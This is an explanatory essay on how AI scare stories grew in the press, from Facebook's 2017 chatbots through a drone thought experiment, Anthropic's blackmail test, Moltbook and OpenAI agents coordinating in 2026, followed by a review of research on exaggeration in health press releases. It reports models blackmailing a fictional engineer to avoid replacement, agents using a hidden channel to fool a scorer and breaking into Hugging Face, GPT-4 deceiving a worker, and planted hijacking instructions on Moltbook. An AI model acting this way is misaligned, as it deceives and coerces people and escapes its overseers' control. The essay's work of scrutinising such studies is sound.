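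The word "panic" seems to come from *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI*, which the technology site BGR had published by 31 July. BGR referred to "the events of this weekend", as though they had just happened, and suggested that Zuckerberg might now change his mind. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow*, which cites Digital Journal, said the AI had "grown fed up" with English and its messages had "spooked" the researchers.

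| Date in 2017 | Source | What became of the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | TheWrap | researchers "had to pause the experiment" |
| 14 July | Fast Company, quoted by Slashdot | "Then they stopped it" |
| By 28 July | Digital Journal | "Researchers shut down AI" |
| 28 July | EEJournal | shut down over "concerns we could lose control of AI" |
| 28 July | IFLScience | "the plug was pulled before it could get any further" |
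| After 30 July | Gadgets 360, from IANS | shut down because "things got out of hand" |
| By 31 July | BGR | Facebook had "no choice but to shut down the system" |

The British newspapers were the last to pick up the story. According to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media*, the Mirror, the Sun, The Independent and the Telegraph ran alarmed stories at about the same time. One tabloid quoted a robotics professor who thought similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots. By then, the press was presenting a note about training settings as evidence of loss of control, with an expert's warning added.

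The story changed gradually as it passed from writer to writer, with most of them making what looked like a small change to the version they had read. It is less clear why the story took off six weeks after the research came out. The most likely reason is the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, though the only evidence for this is the timing. In *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017), The Logical Indian accused the press of exploiting the quarrel.

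### The corrections

On 31 July, Batra called the doomsday coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post. He explained that agents often find unintuitive ways to raise their reward, and that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. If it were, he wrote, every AI researcher would have been "shutting down AI" every time they stopped a job on a machine.

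The false shutdown story had some basis in fact, and an accurate report could have used the word "stopped". Lewis told Snopes that when the agents weren't using English as people do, "we stopped those experiments", and then used other techniques. When BOOM asked Mark Wilson whether the bots had been shut down, he said he understood that the team had reprogrammed them, which probably meant switching them off for a moment. He added that this was "a point where literalism is difficult".

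On the same day as Batra's post, the technology site Gizmodo published a correction, McKay's *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (2017). McKay got the main point right but wrongly described the project as an effort to develop a "generative adversarial network". In such a system, one network produces fakes, such as images of faces, while a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by beating the other. Facebook's agents competed for items such as hats and didn't judge whether anything was real. The mistake came from Fast Company, where Mark Wilson had used the term for a kind of "AI vs. AI dogfighting". Snopes also quoted that passage without comment.

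Other corrections also contained errors. The Register reported that a software bug had been found and fixed, but leaving English out of the score was a training choice, and the program behaved in line with that score. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, wrote that the bots "received points for efficiency", but they received points only for items. The Logical Indian concluded that Facebook had shut the AI down "because it was too dumb", which changed the supposed reason but repeated the mistaken claim of a shutdown. The Independent amended its text to say that nobody had been afraid of the results but kept its headline about robots being shut down.

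The corrections also left favorable claims about the agent unchallenged. McKay quoted Facebook's statement that the agent matched human negotiators, and joked that professional negotiators should be the ones to panic. Rash thought it important that people couldn't tell they were talking to a machine. A reader who trusted the corrections would have stopped worrying about a robot uprising but still believed that Facebook had built a negotiator as good as a person.

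Facebook did little to correct the record. BOOM noted that the company had issued no statement, although a spokesperson did tell Rash that the language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". Fox News's copy of BGR's article, Wehner's *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI* (2017), is dated 26 September and has no correction. In October, KAUST (2017), a Saudi university, introduced an interview with one of its computer science professors by repeating the false story that the team had switched the robots off because humans could not understand them.

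The story also got into academic writing. *New Media and Society* accepted *If software is narrative* (2018), a study of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA that opens with the Facebook episode as an example of moral panic. The article blames an unclear press release, technical misunderstanding and an appetite for sensation. That diagnosis is fair, but the article also describes the researchers as "forced to terminate an experiment" and credits Facebook with a correction admitting that it had shut off the project. It cites McKay's Gizmodo article for that correction. Lewis had said publicly that the project was never shut down.

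The story kept circulating after these corrections, though it would take experiments to show whether corrections change what readers believe. USA Today published another fact check of the shutdown story in July 2021, four years after Batra's post, and the chatbots came up again in 2026 as a comparison for Moltbook, a social network for bots.

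## Later stories: a drone, a blackmail test and a social network for bots

The stories about Google and Facebook were based on research papers, so readers could check the headlines against the papers. Of three later alarming stories, the one about a drone came from a remark in a talk, and the one about a social network for bots came from screenshots of a site where people could pose as bots. The one about blackmail came from a well-documented safety test, but journalists still misreported it.

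### A drone that attacked its operator, 2023

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a London conference on military aircraft held by the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation. The Society published highlights of the event online, and Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the most striking passage on 1 June. In it, Hamilton describes a simulated test in which a drone was sent to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead for each strike. In his account, the drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated the human's refusals as interference and attacked the operator.

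Gizmodo Australia quoted Hamilton speaking in the first person. "We trained the system" not to kill the operator by taking away points if it did, he said, and the drone then began destroying the tower the operator used to call off strikes.

The story makes sense as a lesson about scoring. If a drone earns points only for destroying missile sites, it misses out on points whenever its operator refuses a strike, and penalizing one way around the refusal leaves other ways open. But reinforcement learning could teach a drone to attack its operator only in a simulator that let it do so and then continue striking without permission. That would be an odd simulator to build, and a reporter who asked about it might have learned that nobody had run the test.

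Motherboard, the technology site of the news company Vice, published its story on 1 June. Its opening, copied in Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test*, described a test "conducted by the U.S. Air Force". The copied passage from the Society had not named who ran the test, though Hamilton's "we" implied that it was the Air Force. The article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4, and Insider and Fox News ran similar stories. The Guardian's *AI-controlled US military drone ‘kills’ its operator in simulated test* (2023) put "kills" in quotation marks in its headline, and its subheading made clear that no real person was harmed.

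These journalists barely exaggerated what the Society had published, but the Society's account was wrong. Some copied reports went further. Firstpost's *Rogue Weapon* said the drone made moves that would have killed the operator if it had carried live ammunition, as if the software exercise had involved a real aircraft. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) examined an Instagram video that said the drone had "a mind of its own".

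Within a day, on 2 June, the Society added a correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reprinted. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and didn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), suggested instead that the colonel's comments "were taken out of context". Hamilton's explanation fits better, since the Society had quoted him describing training that never took place.

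Vice's rewritten headline said an official "misspoke" about a drone "Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test" (reposted in mesazona's *DRONE FEVER*, 2023), but a hurried reader could still conclude that there had been a test. Tuquero, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim false. Full Fact was a little more careful, saying it could not verify what simulations the Air Force or its partners might have run and had no details of where the thought experiment came from. The evidence against the story is therefore mostly statements from the officer who started it and from his employer.

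### An invented office, 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing the company's tests of the model. In one test the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the finding that Claude "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". The Decoder reported that it did so in 84% of test runs, even when the emails described a replacement with similar values.

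News coverage followed the next day. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) included the most important condition, that the blackmail was simulated, in its headline. Other outlets mentioned it further down. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, referred to a "fictional test" in the summary below the headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) opened with the model's ability to "scheme, deceive and attempt to blackmail humans when faced with shutdown".

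Some coverage also changed who was blackmailed. In the test, the victim was a single fictional engineer who appeared in emails. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* presented the victims as Anthropic's own staff, though the subheading mentioned a simulation. HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) referred to more than one engineer and described them as having "threatened" the model. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, recorded that models had "issued blackmail threats against engineers". The entry called the source "research experiments" but gave readers no way to tell that the engineers were fictional.

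Most people who read past the headline would have learned that this was a simulation. Its design was harder to convey, and Anthropic published a full account only in June. In the main version, Anthropic had a model play "Alex", an agent that read a company's emails and could send its own without approval. Anthropic told it to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that a new executive called Kyle was having an affair and would replace it that day with a system that had a different goal.

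The researchers then closed off the alternatives to blackmail with emails implying that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They ran the finished scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies. In a second version they kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, and in a control version they removed both. The table shows how often some of the models attempted blackmail.

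| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 0% |

Since no model blackmailed anyone in the control version, the threat and the conflict must have caused the behaviour. But the rates depended heavily on details. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero when the conflict over goals was removed, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from about zero to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. A figure like 96% describes one model in one scenario, which the researchers had tuned on that model. It does not estimate how often Claude blackmails people, and Anthropic knew of no real case.

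Anthropic's account discloses all this, but some of its sentences are stronger than its results. It says models "consistently chose harm over failure", although a few of the 16 did so rarely or never. It also says one model's plan "emerged entirely from its own reasoning about its goals", which is hard to reconcile with the rewritten prompts.

Some coverage of the June account was more reassuring than the original. Fortune (2025) kept the phrase "constructed scenario", even for the grimmest variant, in which most models let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. It also reported that current models "are not in a position to engage in these scenarios", whereas Anthropic had advised caution about giving them sensitive information with little supervision.

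Goldman (2025), also in Fortune, argued that neither hiding test results nor turning every safety issue into a "salacious headline about AI gone rogue" would keep the public safe. A company whose most candid disclosures bring its worst headlines has a reason to disclose less.

### The argument over such tests

Some of the exaggeration may start with the researchers. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued this in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on "scheming" (AI systems covertly pursuing goals people don't want them to have) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

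Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes. When a chimp called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", they took the signs as evidence of language without asking how often such pairs would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction with another chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs. Funding for the field soon dried up.

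Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming: too much anecdote, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and too many words like "pretending" that imply a mind. They argue that the blackmail scenario shows models can produce such behaviour but gives little idea of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting. They also suspect that some results alarm people mainly because of the story used to set up the test. For example, nobody would worry if a model wavered after being told to recommend dessert A and also that dessert B is better. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down has much the same problem, but people cite it as evidence of a threat to humanity.

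Summerfield and colleagues also describe a story that lost details as it spread. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-4 that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and had claimed to be blind. The New York Times used the episode in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. Later accounts often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing for the model. They blame other academics as well as journalists for this.

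People who run such tests have accepted part of the criticism, especially that any study of how likely a behaviour is needs controls, but they reject other parts. Anthropic explained in the main text of its blackmail study that it had ruled out other options, though Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the researchers "admit" this in supplementary materials. The study also had a control condition. Defenders also say the purpose was to find failures. If a company believes its training stops a model from harming the people it works for, one repeatable counterexample proves the company wrong, even in a far-fetched scenario.

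The two sides also disagree about whether words like "goal" and "belief" suit a model. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals nothing about how the actor behaves offstage. Defenders answer that users deal with the character, so it makes sense to use these words for the character. Describing deception seems to require them anyway, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself.

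In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or in real use. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed Kyle because it recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. The evidence isn't strong, because the model itself sorted the runs into real and test, and Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

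The critics are right about frequency, and the press mostly went wrong on that point. The tests established that safety training in 2025 did not reliably prevent blackmail, but they cannot support the word "would" in HuffPost's headline, which is a prediction about ordinary use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems, with newer models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents.

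### Moltbook, 2026

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Within days, posts appeared about a new religion, overthrowing humans and private channels that people couldn't read. Kahn's article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) quotes a technology site on an AI that wanted others "to invent a secret language to avoid humans". Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes people.

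*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), written for the Associated Press, took a calmer view. It quoted experts who thought the agents were imitating Reddit posts and science fiction, and included a section explaining that Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, had not arrived. Fortune published the article under a headline in which the agents "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans", three days after publishing Kahn's article criticising such headlines.

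People were heavily involved in Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the roughly 1.6 million registered agents, Huamani reported. It also found a flaw that let anyone with the right skills post as any agent. According to Kahn, a researcher traced the three most popular screenshots about private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

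Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement across the site using 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, and then decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, which become less regular when its owner tells it to post. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, classing results below 0.5 as regular and those above 1 as irregular, which Li took as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to classify, 26.5% were regular, 36.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between.

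Li then looked for the first agent to post on each of six themes that had gone viral:

- Irregular posters started three themes: machine consciousness, the religion and the promotion of cryptocurrencies.
- An agent in the middle range started the anti-human manifestos.
- For the secret language and for posts about "my human", the first agent had posted too rarely to classify.

No theme came from a clearly regular poster, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Only four themes had originators Li could classify, and four agents picked at random from all those Li could classify would include no regular poster about 29% of the time. Li also had no posts whose true authorship was known, so the method's error rate is unknown.

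A shutdown provided some better evidence. After the security flaw came to light, the site closed for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. The share of posts with anti-human content fell to a third of its earlier level, as one would expect if people had been behind much of it. The share of posts about a secret language hardly changed, so Li's data don't settle whether people or agents began that theme, the one that most resembles the 2017 story.

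Kahn asked Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers on Facebook's bargaining paper, about the parallel with 2017. "It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out over and over again", Batra said, with people reading intentions into things that have ordinary mechanical explanations. But Kahn pointed out that the mechanisms differed. Facebook's agents drifted from English during training, whereas Moltbook's agents had finished training, so they could not learn anything lasting from their posts. They were probably writing what a bot on such a forum seemed likely to write, and their training data would have included the 2017 press coverage. Batra called this "an echo of an echo of an echo".

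Unlike many corrections of the Facebook story, Kahn's article gave readers some reasons to worry. The exposed database put private data at risk, and some posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. An agent that only imitates plotting can still do damage if it can access its owner's computer. Kahn also thought it quite likely that future agents, trained with more reinforcement learning and made to cooperate, would find private ways to communicate.

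### Agents that did coordinate, July 2026

Five months later, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test did communicate without permission, using a hidden channel rather than a new language. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

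OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 later joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

Earlier public accounts, which described agents looking for answers or cheating to finish a test, were broadly accurate but understated what the investigators found. They left out hundreds of agents organising themselves into joint projects. Readers who had learned from the 2017 coverage and from Moltbook to dismiss any headline about bots conspiring would have been wrong to do so here. Calling this a revolt against humanity would still be an exaggeration, because the agents were trying to get a passing score.

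The record is also limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked this in the text.

### Where each claim grew

The table covers these four cases and the two older ones, starting with the claims that went wrong earliest.

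| Case | Step at which the claim grew | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone, 2023 | The speaker, before any news report | A thought experiment became a test |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Screenshots on social media, then headlines | Posts of uncertain authorship became the plans of bots |
| Google Translate, 2016 | The company's announcement, then news reports | A caveat disappeared and a pattern of numbers became a secret language |
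| Blackmail test, 2025 | Partly the announcement, mostly headlines | Behaviour in a scenario built to provoke it became a habit of the model |
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | Copied reports | A changed setting became a shutdown |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | None found | Early accounts were milder than the record |

Five of the six claims became exaggerated, but case histories can't show how common exaggeration is, because an accurate headline such as Semafor's would never have become a case history on its own.

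The cases also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Vice's article on the drone drew tens of thousands of interactions, but some people may have shared it to mock it.

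## Studies of where exaggeration enters science news

The best measurements of how often exaggeration happens, and at which step, come from health research. In the best-known study, Sumner and colleagues compared British university press releases from 2011 with the papers they described and the resulting news.

### University press releases and the news

Many health studies only observe that two things go together, such as drinking wine and getting cancer. For these studies, the coders placed the main claim of each text on a seven-step scale. The lowest steps were for texts that made no claim or denied any relation, followed by "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". They took the main claim of a press release or news story from its title and first two sentences, and that of a paper from its abstract and discussion.

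They also graded any advice, from none to explicit advice to the reader. For experiments on animals, cells or simulations, they noted whether the text presented the result as one about people. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated on a given scale if it went further than the paper. These exaggerations are much smaller than reporting a changed setting as a shutdown, and a press officer who replaces "linked to" with "boosts" may only want a shorter sentence.

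Of the relevant press releases, 40% gave stronger or more direct advice than the paper did, and 33% made a stronger causal claim. Among releases about non-human studies, 36% went further than the paper in applying the result to people. When a release exaggerated its advice, 58% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not.

Sumner and colleagues express this link as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of stories with the exaggeration for each story without it:

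- When the release exaggerated, 58% of stories did and 42% did not, so the odds were 58 ÷ 42 = 1.38.
- When the release did not, 17% of stories did and 83% did not, so the odds were 17 ÷ 83 = 0.205.
- The odds ratio is 1.38 ÷ 0.205 = 6.7.

The published odds ratio is 6.5. The small difference arises because the researchers' model uses unrounded data and allows for similarities between stories about the same release. An odds ratio of 6.5 here means that exaggeration was about 3.4 times as likely (58% versus 17%), not 6.5 times.

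The odds ratios were larger for causal claims (20) and for animal studies (56). The animal figure is very imprecise because only 48 of those releases led to any news, and the data are compatible with values from 15 to 211.

The same numbers suggest that roughly three quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice came from a release that already had it. About 172 of the 360 stories relevant to advice came from exaggerated releases, and 58% of those, or about 100, exaggerated the advice. Of the other 188 stories, 17%, or about 32, did so. For causal claims, the share that came from exaggerated releases was about 70%. Journalists added exaggeration of their own in only 10% to 18% of the stories whose releases had none, depending on the type of claim.

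Sumner and colleagues put most of the blame for exaggeration on competition between universities and on the pressure on journalists to write more in less time. They didn't conclude that press officers were to blame. Scientists approve most university releases, and in a small survey a surprising number of them admitted that their own releases were exaggerated.

### Journals and a replication

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to 534 press releases from eight leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. Journal releases exaggerated less often than university releases, although scientists usually have less say in journal releases. This counts against many scientists' belief that they restrain press officers.

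Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), from the same group at Cardiff University, repeated the university study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text.

| Source of the releases and kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when it did not | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities, 2011: advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
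| Universities, 2011: cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Universities, 2011: animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Journals, 2011: advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Journals, 2011: cause | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Universities, 2014–15: advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15: cause | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| Universities, 2014–15: animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 |

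The result for causal claims is very stable, but the one for advice disappeared in the replication. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study links chocolate with a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add that people shouldn't eat too much of it. Coders would count that warning as exaggerated advice because the paper doesn't contain it. The same problem affects the 2011 results, so the 6.5 for advice probably deserves less weight than the 20 for causal claims.

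The share of releases that exaggerated the relevance of animal research to people fell from 36% in the first sample to 21% in the second. In 2014, most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about animal research, including in their press releases. Before that, some press officers had left out the mice to avoid drawing attention to the laboratories. This made the research sound more relevant to patients, though they had little intention of hyping it.

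The measured rate of exaggeration also depends on which differences in wording count. Readers don't consistently treat "might cause" as stronger than "linked to". *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports exaggerated causal claims in 19% of the 2011 university releases, rather than 33%, when only jumps to "can cause" or "causes" are counted. The link between exaggeration in releases and exaggeration in news remained under this stricter definition.

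### Does exaggeration win coverage?

The 2011 university sample contains little evidence that exaggeration helps press releases get into the news, which is the obvious reason to exaggerate them. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one story, compared with 52% of the others. For causal claims the figures were 57% and 50%, and for animal studies 50% and 43%. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Universities that exaggerated more often did not get more of their releases into the news.

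Sumner and colleagues reasonably read this as a lack of evidence that exaggeration helps releases get coverage, but it doesn't show that there is no benefit. In all three comparisons, and in all three from the replication, exaggerated releases got coverage more often, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. The data are compatible with gains of 20 points or more. A Dutch study of 129 university releases, described by Bratton and colleagues, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, though the range of uncertainty started just above 1. Results for the journal releases were mixed, as exaggerated advice went with less coverage and exaggerated causal claims with more. A modest advantage for exaggeration therefore seems quite possible.

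Exaggerated press releases may simply concern more exciting research. To avoid this problem, the experimenters in one study gave trainee journalists sets of press releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect which releases the trainees picked. They said they chose mainly by topic and audience size.

The 2016 study also tested whether caveats put journalists off. Because caveats were rare, the researchers pooled the university and journal samples, which gave them 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. About one release in seven qualified its advice or its causal claim. Of the releases with a caveat about cause, 63% got coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. Releases with a caveat about advice got less coverage than those without one, 48% compared with 56%, but this difference was within the range of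 chance.

Caveats carried over from press releases into the news much as exaggerations did. When a release had a caveat about causation, 46% of stories included one, so a bit more than half dropped a caveat that the journalist had probably seen. When the release had no such caveat, only 10% of stories included one. Sumner and colleagues warn that journalists might ignore caveats more often if every release had them.

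### Spin that starts in the paper

These studies use the paper as their baseline, so they can't measure how much exaggeration starts there. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, also checked the papers. They examined 70 press releases about medical trials, along with the papers behind them, for "spin", meaning reporting that stresses the benefit of a treatment more than the results justify. In a typical case, a trial fails on its main measure, but the researchers' conclusions emphasize a minor measure that came out well.

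The researchers found spin in the conclusions of 28 of the 70 abstracts. Spin appeared in 93% of the press releases for papers whose abstracts had it, and in 17% of the releases for the other papers. Spin in the abstract was the only factor that predicted spin in the release after the researchers adjusted for the type of journal and the size of the trial. It made no difference whether a press officer wrote the release or whether the trial had commercial funding.

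For 41 of the trials they also found a news story. Seventeen of these trials had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of those, both the release and the news repeated it. Of the 24 trials with no spin in the abstract, three had releases that introduced it, and the news repeated it each time. In total, 21 news stories contained spin, so journalists can have added very little that wasn't already in the abstract or the release.

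Yavchitz and colleagues then tested whether the difference mattered to expert readers. Pairs of assessors judged the treatment from only the full paper, the press release or the news. They rated it beneficial in 54% of cases when they read the paper and in 79% when they read the press release. The sample is small, and the two people who coded spin agreed only moderately (0.56, compared with 0.88 for Sumner and colleagues' coders).

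Spin of this kind is still common. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 35 of 66 abstracts of allergy and immunology trials that had failed on their main measure. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* covers 35 reports and concludes that clinical trials have the highest rates of spin. In the 2020 study, Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of papers with only correlational evidence already made causal claims. They had to exclude those papers because a press release can't exaggerate a claim that is already at the top of the scale.

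Claims may also be stronger in abstracts than in the papers they summarise. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of each paper's main claim in different parts of the text. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion, so a journalist who reads only the abstract would tend to see a stronger claim than the one in the discussion.

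### Does the release cause the exaggeration?

Exaggeration in press releases is strongly linked to exaggeration in news, but the link may not be causal. The paper's own wording may mislead the press officer and the journalist separately, and Yavchitz and colleagues' results give some support to this explanation. The scientist may also repeat the release's overstatement in interviews, in which case rewriting the release would change little. Some topics may also make scientists, press officers and journalists all more likely to exaggerate.

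The publicity around the 2014 study provided a rough test. Bratton and colleagues looked at press releases that universities and the study's journal issued in the six months after it appeared, and compared them with releases from the same months a year earlier. The share of releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 28% to 13%. The share of news stories that did so fell from 30% to 20%, which could have been chance.

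A smaller drop in the news is what one would expect if releases do influence it. Suppose that about 70% of the stories about overstated releases are overstated, and about 15% of the stories about other releases. Then the expected shares in the news are:

- 2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% = 30%
- 2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% = 22%

These are close to what the researchers observed. If the link is causal, halving overstatement in press releases would reduce it in the news by only about a quarter. But the study can't show why the releases changed. The rate in 2011 was 19%, so the 2014 rate may just have been unusually high.

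Adams and colleagues avoided this problem in their trial by choosing at random which press releases got suggestions about their claims, about an explicit statement on cause and effect, or about both. They counted a claim as matching the evidence if it used words such as "may" for a correlational study or direct wording for an experiment. They then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each story's press release belonged to.

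| What the news contained | Suggestion made | No suggestion made | Final release had this feature | Final release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

The first two columns of figures compare the randomly assigned groups. Of the three differences between these groups, only the one for headlines was too large to attribute to chance. The differences by final wording are much larger, but they are only associations.

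The differences between the randomised groups were small because their press releases ended up much alike. Most drafts already matched the evidence before the researchers saw them. The researchers suggested changes to only 22 headlines, and the press offices accepted nine. In the groups with suggestions, 76% of final headlines were suitably worded, compared with 70% in the others. Explicit caveats about causation had also become more common in drafts, rising from under 10% in 2014 and 2015 to over 30% during the trial. The press offices that volunteered may already have been changing their habits.

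The trial's one clear result, the effect on headlines, may be partly luck. News headlines were 28 percentage points more likely to be suitable when the release's headline was suitable. Even if that whole difference were causal, the 6-point gap between the groups' releases should have produced a gap of less than 2 points in the news, but the trial found 4. All of the gain came from the group that received both kinds of suggestion, and the group that received only the suggestions about claims did slightly worse than the control group.

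The result for statements about cause and effect was not clear enough to rule out chance, but it fits a causal explanation better. Such statements appeared in 40% of releases with the suggestions and 17% without them. If a fifth of news stories repeat the statement when the release has it, and almost none include it otherwise, the news should differ by 4 or 5 percentage points, and the trial found a difference of 5. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from models that weight the stories differently. Stories almost never included these statements when their releases didn't, even though journalists could have found the information in the papers, so journalists seem to have relied on the releases.

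Adams and colleagues found that 55% of releases reached the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more suitable claims. This is encouraging, but the releases differed so little that the trial would have missed a moderate loss of coverage. It also couldn't test the effect of adding hype to a release, because the researchers only tried to make wording fit the evidence.

This evidence suggests that press releases influence the wording of health news, probably a good deal for causal claims, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Much of the exaggeration clearly exists before the press office is involved.

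### Detecting exaggeration automatically

The journal study alone took about 700 days of work to code by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the process. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, built a test from 663 pairs of sentences, using expert labels from the Cardiff studies. Each pair has the main conclusion of a paper's abstract and the matching sentence from its press release. The release exaggerated the conclusion in 144 pairs, matched it in 406 and downplayed it in 113. Downplaying was almost as common as exaggeration in this sample, which studies that count only exaggeration would miss.

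Their system gave a language model a sentence to complete, such as "Scientists claim this, reporters claim that, the reporters' claims are ...", and checked which word it predicted. Words like "preliminary" counted as a sign of downplaying, and words like "wrong" as a sign of exaggeration. The system also learned from the related task of judging how strong a single claim is. It scored 47 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 29 for a model that learned from labelled examples in the ordinary way. A score of 47 is far too low to replace human coders, although today's much stronger models would probably do better.

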